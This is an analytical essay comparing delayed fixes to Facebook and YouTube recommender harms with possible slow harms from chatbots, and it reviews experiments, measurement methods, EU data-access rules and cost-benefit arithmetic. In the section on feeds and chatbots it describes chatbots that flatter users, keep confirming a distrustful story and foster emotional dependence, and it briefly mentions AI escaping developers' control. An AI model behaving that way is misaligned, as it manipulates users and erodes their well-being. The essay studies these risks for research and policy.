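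Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the essay contained hardly any evidence of a problem. Two of the four links supporting its list of side effects led to news articles, which Shah does not trust. The third led to a paper on what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah pointed out that email could just as easily cause that effect. He was not convinced that recommender systems were harmless either. But he thought that people who can't say what is wrong with a system also can't say whether a change will make it better or worse.

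On 18 October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay, which now calls the evidence for specific harms "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument, that work on recommender systems would help researchers align more advanced AI, because it did not depend on those harms. They also maintained that some changes, such as ranking posts by what users would endorse on reflection, would be good in almost any case. Shah doubted this too. For instance, a system that favoured posts bridging political divides might stop recommending news and leave people ignorant.

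Most of the experiments on feeds came out after this exchange, and on polarization they mostly support Shah. The best evidence against him comes from the trial in which Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile political posts in people's X feeds. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Ranking by engagement would therefore tend to show people more political posts in general, including hostile ones. Before the trial, 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile. If a ranking raised the political share to 40% with the same mix, hostile posts would go from 10.6% to 13.2% of the feed. In the trial, an increase of about that size made people 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party.

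Piccardi and colleagues think that engagement ranking is probably already having this effect. But Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranked feed with the chronological one and found no difference in affective polarization after seven weeks. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that deep political identities may need longer to shift. This may be true of party loyalty, but feelings towards the other party shifted within a week when Piccardi and colleagues changed the posts.

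The evidence for other harms has improved more. X's algorithm shifted opinions on policy, and the Twitter study suggests that the algorithm's tilt to the right predates the change of owner in 2022. Whether this shift is a harm depends partly on what one thinks of the opinions, although people of any party might object to a company's software changing their opinions without being asked to. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being from switching the algorithm on or off. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges covers a period when the site did not yet rank posts, so it does not measure the effects of ranking.

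The Meta trials also support Shah's point about not knowing which changes would help. People who stopped seeing reshared posts learned less about the news. People given a chronological feed saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, so a government that had banned ranking in 2021 to fight misinformation might have increased it.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the argument's first step. Recommender systems sometimes spread more false, hostile or borderline material than an available alternative would have, as Facebook's did when it gave weight to angry reactions. Researchers have not established that ranking made attention, political life or mental health worse for a large number of people.

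### What staff suspected and why companies waited

At Facebook, data scientists had proposed fixes long before the company adopted them. The company also had a working version of the wider fix. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, when Mark Zuckerberg declined to extend the limit on reshared posts if doing so reduced engagement. James Barnes, a former employee, gave them an explanation closer to the argument's second step. He said Facebook had hoped its ranking would bring people together, but the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. That may explain why Facebook launched the change, but not how it acted in the two years after the first warnings.

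YouTube's staff also raised concerns early. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of a 2019 Bloomberg News investigation, draws on conversations with more than 20 people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. In 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer who left in 2016, had proposed keeping videos that nearly broke the rules on the site but out of recommendations. YouTube's head of policy received the proposal, and the company turned it down before adopting the same idea in January 2019.

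Other employees who wanted to flag troubling videos or track their popularity were told not to rock the boat. According to one former executive, lawyers advised staff outside moderation not to search for such videos, because knowing about them would weaken the company's legal position. If so, YouTube's ignorance was partly deliberate, and better research methods would not have fixed it.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company in frustration may remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else, and said it had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016. Google's chief executive also rejected a plan in October 2017 to pay video makers according to engagement, in part because he feared it would worsen filter bubbles, according to two people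 familiar with the discussion. A third said the plan was too complicated. Managers could evidently act on a suspicion about a new project, but they were slower to act when it meant giving up existing viewing time.

The dates allow a rough estimate of how much of each delay came from not knowing about the harm. Facebook's ranking ran for about 27 months before the partial fix of spring 2020, and the first internal sign came about 6 months in, so ignorance accounts for about a fifth of the delay. YouTube made its change in January 2019, 82 months after adopting its watch-time objective. Zunger made his proposal by the end of 2016, at most 57 months in, so ignorance accounts for at most 70% of that delay. Earlier knowledge could have helped YouTube's viewers considerably, but it would have helped Facebook's users much less unless the company had also acted faster.

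Zunger made an informed guess about how people exploit rules, but he had not measured what recommendations did to viewers. Facebook's managers had surveys and memos about the harm, and precise figures for the comments and shares they would lose by fixing it. When a company can measure the losses from a correction to within a fraction of a percent but can only guess at the benefit, delay is easy to defend. Slow research and commercial incentives therefore reinforce each other, and both help explain the delay.

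The second step is therefore wrong as a general claim, although it fits the research on attention, where no harm had been proven. This doesn't make correction after release any more dependable, because users are no better off when a company knows about a harm but waits because it prefers the engagement than when it waits because it doesn't know.

### What feeds and chatbots have in common

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make the most detailed case that language models share the conditions behind the delay. They argue that harm can build up over many answers that are each acceptable. In their example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many conversations, the chatbot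 keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the person accepts.

An invented calculation shows how small steps could add up. Suppose each reply moves the person 0.5% of the remaining way towards the belief that nobody can be trusted. A reviewer who reads one reply would see nothing worth reporting. After 200 replies, the person has moved:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the way

If half the replies had pushed equally hard in the other direction, the person would have ended up roughly where they started. The danger depends less on how hard each reply pushes than on whether the replies keep pushing the same way, which nobody can tell from a single reply.

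Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such patterns "trajectory neglect". They give three reasons why people overlook slow harm: it has no dramatic event to attract attention, its causes are hard to separate from the rest of a person's life, and it requires choices about what to measure and for how long. All three apply to feeds as well. The comparison rests on a loop that both technologies share:

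| Step | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the user | Clicks, follows and viewing time | Requests, corrections and personal details |
| Infer something | Likely interests | Goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Adapt | Choose and order existing posts | Write explanations, questions and advice |
| Start again | New data for the ranking | Stored memories and the user's next request |

The feedback loop between user and system may be tighter in a chatbot than in a feed. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can answer the user's latest objection and ask for information the user had not planned to give. If the chatbot has a memory, a mistaken assumption from one conversation can carry over to the next. The same chatbot may also help with work, shopping and a failing marriage, so something it inferred in one setting can influence its advice in another.

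Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis about how chatbots could do harm. Their evidence on actual users is largely the three-week trial of flattering chatbots and the four-week ChatGPT trial, which found no significant effects of the conditions it assigned. Shah's objection to the essay on recommender systems, that a plausible mechanism is not evidence of harm, applies here too. But the paper does establish the narrower point that a company can't show a chatbot to be safe for months of use by checking its answers one at a time.

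Business incentives could also carry over. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe five shared features: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They expected companies to face pressure to put advertisements into chatbot conversations, where users would struggle to tell whether the chatbot recommended a product because it was good or because its maker had paid. Advertising also rewards companies for collecting personal information, and people may volunteer more of it to an assistant they treat as a friend.

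These five features do not apply equally well to language models. Virality is mainly a property of social networks. AI can fill those networks with false posts, but a private answer to one person does not spread by itself. Lock-in also works differently, because people stay on Facebook for their friends, while a chatbot user can leave without friends having to move too. That user still loses whatever the assistant has learned about them, and perhaps something that feels like a friendship. This attachment can be strong, as users showed when they demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it, though few people still chose the model by the time OpenAI finally removed it.

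Advertising is the most important of the five, because it connects a company's income to the time people spend. Subscriptions weaken that connection, because a subscriber who chats for five hours a day pays the same as one who chats for five minutes, and costs the company more in computing. But subscriptions don't remove the incentive, since people who rarely use a service tend to cancel it. OpenAI's late 2025 goal of 5% more daily users resembles the targets that Facebook and YouTube had set.

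### Where chatbots are easier to correct

Conversations record more about users than clicks do. A video platform can see that someone watched six videos about dieting but not why, whereas a chatbot user may explain that they have stopped eating. Providers can search conversations for such signs, and many users describe their experiences in public. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses software to sort public posts about AI by the type of harm they describe. Posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, surged after particular releases and events, as did posts by people grieving for an AI companion.

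This method detects a harm as soon as people write about it, whereas incident databases record it only after press reports or formal documents appear, and experts can take months or years to revise their lists of risks. It works best when people know that something has happened to them. Someone who loses an AI companion to a software update notices the same day, but a person who calls their friends a little less each month has nothing to post about and may not mention it to the chatbot either.

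A provider can also restore an older model exactly, because a trained model is a file of fixed numbers. Restoring an old ranking formula does less. If Facebook had returned to its 2017 formula in 2019, it would have been ranking posts from publishers and parties that had already learned to write for the new one. Saved models could also help researchers. They can no longer test the recommender that YouTube used in 2016, but a company that keeps its old models could let them question a 2025 model in 2035. The company would also have to keep the surrounding software, since memory settings and standing instructions can change how the same model behaves, as Li and colleagues point out.

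Experiments should also capture more of a chatbot's effect than of a feed's. A trial that randomly assigns individuals misses a feed's network-wide effects, but most of a chatbot's effect on a user probably comes from that user's own conversations, so such a trial can measure it. Some effects still spread to other people, as when half a class has chatbots write its essays and teachers may change the homework for everyone.

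### Where chatbots are harder to study

Outsiders can see much less of a chatbot's output than of a social network's. Zaman and colleagues could collect 193 million posts going back to 2012 because the pages that published them were public and Facebook offered a tool for retrieving them, CrowdTangle, until August 2024. No comparable archive of private chatbot conversations exists. Anyone can put test questions to a chatbot, which is an advantage over a personalized feed, but a tester with a new account learns only how it answers new users, and its answers may be different for someone who has confided in it for a year.

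Averages are harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a feed, because people use a feed mainly to look at posts but use the same chatbot for programming, medical questions, homework and grief. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and argue that many did not set out to do so. For example, someone who asks for help with a tense email may start to complain about the colleague who will receive it, and find the reply comforting.

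Suppose that these emotional conversations lowered the well-being of that 25% by 0.06 SD, as much as five extra weeks on Facebook did, and other uses had no effect. Average well-being across all users would fall by only 0.015 SD. By the formula in the first section, a trial of ordinary users would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect this drop, while a trial of only those who used chatbots for emotional support would need 4,400. If other uses improved people's lives, for example by saving them time, the average might not fall at all.

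Companies may also replace a model before a long study of it is finished. The four-week ChatGPT trial tested GPT-4o, but Shi and colleagues' analysis of the trial appeared in June 2026, four months after OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT. Frequent changes also make it harder to tell which change caused an effect, even with a decade of data. Zaman and colleagues estimated the effect of a Facebook update from June 2016 that favoured posts by friends and family. The political share of posts showed no clear change for two years and then rose, by up to 9.1% after four years. But Facebook launched a much larger ranking change in January 2018, so the later update may have caused most of the rise. The researchers warn that the effect of one change can spill over into estimates of the next.

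A provider that releases several models a year creates the same problem in a shorter time. A year-long study can still estimate the effect of using whatever chatbot is current, which parents or a school would want to know. The study is much less useful to an engineer who has to decide which of five updates to undo.

The third step of the argument is therefore about half right. Providers are in a better position than Facebook was in 2018 to deal with faults in a model's answers, because they can test the model thousands of times and restore an earlier version. But they face much the same delay with gradual effects on people, and outside researchers may face a longer one.

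### Harms that end with the correction and harms that outlast it

How much a late correction matters depends on whether people recover. Suppose a product impairs one million more people each year, and they stay impaired at least until its maker fixes it. After T years, T million people are impaired and the harm totals T²/2 million person-years. If everyone recovers as soon as the product is fixed, that is the total harm. If the impairment lasts another 20 years, the total grows by 20T million person-years.

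| Fixed after | Everyone recovers at once | Impairment lasts another 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 million person-years | 42 million person-years |
| 4 years | 8 million person-years | 88 million person-years |

Waiting two more years adds 6 million person-years of harm if people recover from it and 46 million if the harm lasts. A company can release a product, learn slowly and still limit the damage if people recover, but if the harm lasts, most of the damage is still to come when the company makes the correction.

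The evidence from feeds includes both effects that fade and effects that last. Adults who blocked mobile internet on their phones did better on an attention test within two weeks, and the anger that hostile posts caused on X had faded by the final survey. But people who started following activist accounts because of X's algorithm kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Deaths are permanent, and failing to learn a skill at the usual age in childhood may also have permanent effects, although no study has followed children long enough to find out.

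Shi and colleagues argue that reliance on chatbots for emotional support tends to sustain itself. They use data from the ChatGPT trial, in which researchers assigned topics at random. Among people told to discuss personal matters for 28 days, the preference for talking to a human about such matters fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who could choose their topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people given impersonal topics. A good experience with a chatbot may lead someone to choose it again and to see friends as less convenient.

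Because the assignment was random, the topics probably caused the shift. The trial recorded preferences only at the start and at the end, so it can't show whether people returned to their friends once the daily conversations stopped. It also recorded only what people said they preferred, and they may have behaved differently. The researchers call this path dependence, but they haven't yet shown that the shift is hard to reverse.

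The argument is strongest for harms that are slow, lasting and not visible in a model's answers. It is weak for faults that anyone can find by testing the model. For slow harms that people recover from, a delay in correcting them may be acceptable if the product is useful enough.

These cases provide little evidence about sudden catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone release a deadly virus or escaping its developers' control. People would notice such a disaster immediately, but trial and error still fails because they might have no chance to try again. Social media companies fixed their systems late, but society survived to benefit from the fixes. Their record is at most weak evidence about how a company would treat warnings of something far worse, because an obvious threat to the company itself changes its incentives.

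Vendrov and Nixon hoped that recommender systems would be good practice for aligning advanced AI, because so many people use them that researchers would get fast feedback. The feedback was fast for clicks and viewing time, but much less so for the effects on users that Vendrov and Nixon most wanted to improve.

### Whether people adapt

One reply is that societies get used to new media and earlier alarms usually faded. In the 1950s American critics blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and the Senate held hearings on them. Hardly anyone now thinks comics corrupted a generation. Worries about radio, television and video games followed a similar course. This history is a good reason to doubt any particular alarm until there is evidence for it, and the small effects found in most social media experiments add to that doubt.

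But an alarm can fade while the harm continues. In 1924 several workers died while making the lead additive for petrol, and some American cities and states banned leaded petrol. Sales resumed in 1926 and public concern faded, but the fuel kept harming people for another half century. The list of past alarms is also biased towards mistaken ones, because people remember correct warnings, such as those about cigarettes, as discoveries rather than alarms.

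People do adapt, which may be one reason fewer American students report persistent sadness than in 2021. But adaptation is also trial and error, so it depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Viewers learned to distrust misleading video titles because they clicked on them and were disappointed. A person whose chatbot agrees with them a little too often doesn't get a similar disappointment to learn from.

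## Ways to learn sooner, and when to act without waiting

Users seldom notice slow harms, so someone else has to look for them. Platforms already have methods for finding slow effects, but they have mostly used these methods to predict their business results.

### Holdout groups that run for months or years

Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer rules against low-quality posts, such as clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A one-month test would have favoured dropping the rules. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after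 three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. The results of Facebook's year-long test of sending fewer notifications also reversed, and the data scientists who ran it wrote in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that they had kept it going on a hunch.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way, and that the literature overstates reversals because they are interesting. But the exceptions they named included changes to content quality, where critics of recommender systems expect harm. There is also little evidence, because platforms run few long experiments and usually stop those with very large effects early.

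An effect can also grow over time without changing direction. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social media ranking takes about a month to reach half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test shows about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

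Most of these holdouts measured activity, but a company could also ask the people in them how they are doing. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment in which some Facebook users saw no advertisements in their feeds. Researchers then used the experiment to study how advertisements affect users' welfare.

A chatbot provider could keep a random group of users on an older model, or give them a new feature such as memory a year late, then survey them and a control group about loneliness and time with friends. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD takes about 4,400 answers per group. If only 5% of people responded, the provider would have to invite 88,000 per group, which is only about 0.01% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The low response rate would be a bigger problem than sample size, because the result would be misleading if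 lonely people were more likely to answer in one group than in the other.

Delaying a new feature is easier to defend than keeping people on a model with a known fault. A year-long holdout also measures the combined effect of all the provider's updates, so it can't show which one to undo.

### Releasing a product one region or school at a time

Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these tests measured effects only on the people viewing the feeds, not on their friends or the people who post. A company can measure these network-wide effects by releasing a product to whole regions or schools at different times, in random order. Facebook did something like this by accident when it opened to one American college after another.

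The cost is precision, because the number of regions now matters more than the number of users. Suppose that average well-being in a region typically drifts by 0.05 SD over six months for unrelated reasons. If 20 regions get the product early and 20 get it late, and the company surveys many people in each, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is:

2.8 × 0.05 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.044 SD

(The 2.8 is the sum of the two bell-curve values in the first section's formula.) With only five regions on each side, the figure doubles to about 0.09 SD, which is larger than the effect of five extra weeks away from Facebook.

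For chatbots, schools and universities are probably the best units to compare. If half of a district's schools got an AI tutor a year before the others, researchers could see how teachers changed the homework they set, as well as how pupils did on tests. This would work for a new tutor or feature, but it would work badly for chatbots in general, because pupils in the waiting schools already have other chatbots on their phones.

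### Measuring people before the launch

A panel is a group of people whom researchers question repeatedly. If the first round of questions comes before a product launches, it provides the baseline that research on short videos lacks. Nobody can collect that baseline for adults who have used chatbots for years, but researchers can still collect one for features that haven't arrived. For example, OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would bring advertisements to ChatGPT across Europe.

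*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) points out that panels are hard to scale up and that what happens to people over a year is hard to trace to one behaviour of a model. People also drop out, and the year-long study of Character.AI users lost nearly 60% of its original group. At that rate, researchers would have to start with 11,000 people per group to finish with 4,400. Using each person's first answers as a baseline reduces the number needed. If first and last answers correlate at 0.8, the study needs 64% fewer people at the end, or about 1,600 per group, which means starting with about 4,000.

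Researchers could also regularly measure attention, mood and friendships in a general panel of people, before anyone knows which products to worry about. If a product later raised concern, they would already have a baseline, though not a comparison group.

### Predicting a slow effect from early signs

All of these methods take as long as the harm does. A surrogate index estimates a long-term effect from a short trial. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a job-training programme in California. Participants' employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate made directly from the nine years of data.

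Researchers start with past data on people whose long-term outcome they know. From these data they learn what outcome to expect for someone with given short-term measures:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term outcome, S stands for the short-term measures, X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand, and E[Y | S, X] is the average outcome among people with those values. The function μ is the surrogate index. Researchers then run a short trial, calculate the index for every participant and compare the groups:

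estimated long-term effect = average μ with the product − average μ without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that past data give this rule for loneliness after a year, on a scale from 0 to 100:

30 + 0.4 × (loneliness after four weeks) − 2 × (evenings a week with friends)

In a new four-week trial, the comparison group has an average loneliness of 40 and spends three evenings a week with friends, so its index is 30 + 16 − 6 = 40. People given a chatbot have an average loneliness of 39 but spend only 2.5 evenings a week with friends, so their index is 30 + 15.6 − 5 = 40.6. The chatbot users are one point less lonely now, but the index predicts that in a year they will be 0.6 points lonelier than the comparison group because they see their friends less.

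*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The trial has to assign people at random. The short-term measures have to capture the product's entire effect on the long-term outcome. The relationship between those measures and the long-term outcome also has to be the same in the new trial as in the old data.

The second assumption fails if the product affects the outcome by another route. For example, the chatbot might also make people worse at settling arguments, which leads them to lose friends, but only after six months. Neither early measure would detect this. If the lost friendships add three points to loneliness, the true effect is 3.6 points, but the index still predicts 0.6.

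The estimate can be wrong even when the early measures capture the whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something else may influence both the early measures and the outcome. For instance, people with a lot of free time use an app more this week and also next year. Past data will then exaggerate how much a rise in this week's use adds to next year's. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure but makes the outcome worse.

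The third assumption can fail because people act on the index. One expert at the workshop described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60 well. A team can then raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, and the figure stops being a good predictor.

Netflix has tested the method more thoroughly than most. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 past experiments with the results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but always answering "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not statistically significant. The 63-day average also included the first 14 days, which made agreement more likely. The index identified 65% of the changes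 that turned out to be clear improvements, and it never recommended one that turned out to be clearly harmful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that estimates made after the first month matched the effect on 18 months of revenue.

Revenue and viewing are easier to predict than loneliness because companies have years of records of them. Nobody has such records for chatbots and well-being. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run some long experiments to check a surrogate index. To learn the index from experiments alone, it needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measures. The invented rule above has two measures, so it would need at least two year-long trials. The published trials of chatbots and well-being have lasted four weeks at most. A company could use the first long trials to judge later models sooner with this method, but the method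 can't replace those trials.

### Data for outside researchers

In August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a multibillion-dollar settlement, subject to court approval. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether these measures work. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024.

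The European Union has tried to restore researchers' access by law. Its Digital Services Act puts the strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40 lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, collect publicly accessible data from these services. Vetted researchers can also request internal data if their project concerns a "systemic risk" such as harm to minors or to mental well-being.

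The second route is slow. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests, meet data security standards and apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the company is based decides, and for most platforms that is the Irish regulator. Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues companies must publish are superficial.

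According to Bruns's notes, regulators had not yet approved any requests for internal data. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to investigate Google's AI summaries. The accounts conflict, though they may refer to different stages of the same application. Either way, very few researchers have received any internal data.

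These rules do not yet give researchers access to chatbots. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether ordinary conversations are also covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. This matters because people confide mostly through the chat function rather than through search.

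The right to public data helps little here because conversations with a chatbot are private, but internal data could help much more. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which would let outsiders examine a holdout group that a company had kept for business reasons. However, a right to data doesn't help if the company never ran the experiment or never asked its users how they were doing.

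### Training for benefit that lasts

Learning about a harm sooner protects users only if developers change the product in response. Denton and colleagues observe that evidence about long-term effects usually appears after developers have built a model and seldom influences how they train the next one. They call relying on people's ratings of single answers "alignment myopia" and want developers to use signals that cover whole conversations, months and even years.

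When recommender platforms moved on from clicks to "long-term value", most of them defined it as continued use. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), for example, Spotify recommended podcasts according to their predicted long-term engagement and counted a 1.7% increase in minutes listened in the eighth week as a success. Sigerson and colleagues also treat predicting the number of daily users after six months as their standard problem.

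A retention target could do more harm in a chatbot than in a podcast app. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that trained its chatbot for retention would count these people as successes.

Asking users is an alternative. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. Few users answer, so platforms train software to predict what the others would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Someone's well-being a year from now is probably harder to predict than their opinion of a video. A model trained to raise a weak prediction may also learn to do so without helping anyone.

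Academic research offers little to build on. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) criticise their field for still mostly testing recommender systems on records of past behaviour, which can't show whether a different system would have served people better.

Denton and colleagues propose a research direction but do not test a method. They also raise the objection that their proposal could be paternalistic. A chatbot trained for a student's long-term benefit might offer only hints when the student wants an essay that is due at midnight. People and cultures also disagree about what a good life is, so someone at the company would have to choose whose idea to train for. Letting users choose between answers and hints would avoid some of this problem, but it would not help those who always choose answers.

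### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of acting

Even with better methods, some results will take years, and a company or government has to decide what to do until then. A rough calculation can help:

expected harm of waiting = probability of harm × harm per user-year × users × years

Suppose a company wants to give its chatbot a companion mode, and 10 million teenagers would use it. All the figures here are invented. There is a 20% chance that the mode is harmful, in which case it costs each user half a good day a year, and a study would take two years. The expected harm of waiting is:

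0.2 × 0.5 × 10 million × 2 = 2 million good days

The safeguard is to keep the mode off for teenagers until the study is finished. They would miss enjoyment worth 0.05 good days each per year, or 1 million good days in total. On these figures, the company should adopt the safeguard now.

The numbers of users and years multiply both sides, so they don't affect this choice unless the safeguard also has a one-off cost, such as building an age check. The choice depends on whether the probability of harm exceeds 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 10%. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

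| Assumption | Expected harm the safeguard would prevent | Cost of the safeguard | Act if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 million days | 1 million days | 10% |
| Safeguard prevents only a fifth of the harm | 0.4 million | 1 million | 50% |
| Safeguard may itself do harm | 2 million | 3 million | 30% |
| Harm lasts ten more years | 22 million | 1 million | 0.9% |
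| Harm lasts and safeguard may do harm | 22 million | 3 million | 2.7% |

The second row matters for rules that people easily evade, such as age limits, although evasion also lowers the cost to those who evade.

The third row adds a 10% chance that the safeguard takes a full good day a year from each user. Safeguards can do harm. In 2012 Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) reports that the people promoting them adapted and became more popular. A ban on companion chatbots could take away the only confidant some teenagers have.

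In the last two rows, each year of use takes away half a good day in that year and in each of the following ten. When harm lasts, acting is worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that could itself do permanent harm, for instance if a teenager who loses that confidant dies by suicide.

A company may reach a different answer from its users, because it loses engagement when it adds a safeguard, while they suffer most of the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

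Waiting is also pointless unless someone is collecting evidence that could change the decision. No study can now supply that evidence for the total effect of short videos on attention, so a government would gain nothing by waiting for it.

Acting everywhere at once has a similar drawback, because it leaves no comparison group to show whether the safeguard was needed. The company could instead switch on the companion mode in a random half of regions. Over two years, the expected loss would be 1 million good days from harm where the mode is on and 0.5 million from the safeguard where it is off. Together, that is 0.5 million more than if the mode stayed off everywhere. But there is an 80% chance of learning that the mode is harmless, after which teenagers everywhere could enjoy it and gain 0.5 million good days a year. The expected gain is 0.4 million a year, so a trial that gave a clear answer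 would make up for the extra loss in about 15 months. If the harm lasted ten more years, the extra loss would be 10.5 million good days and would take about 26 years to make up.
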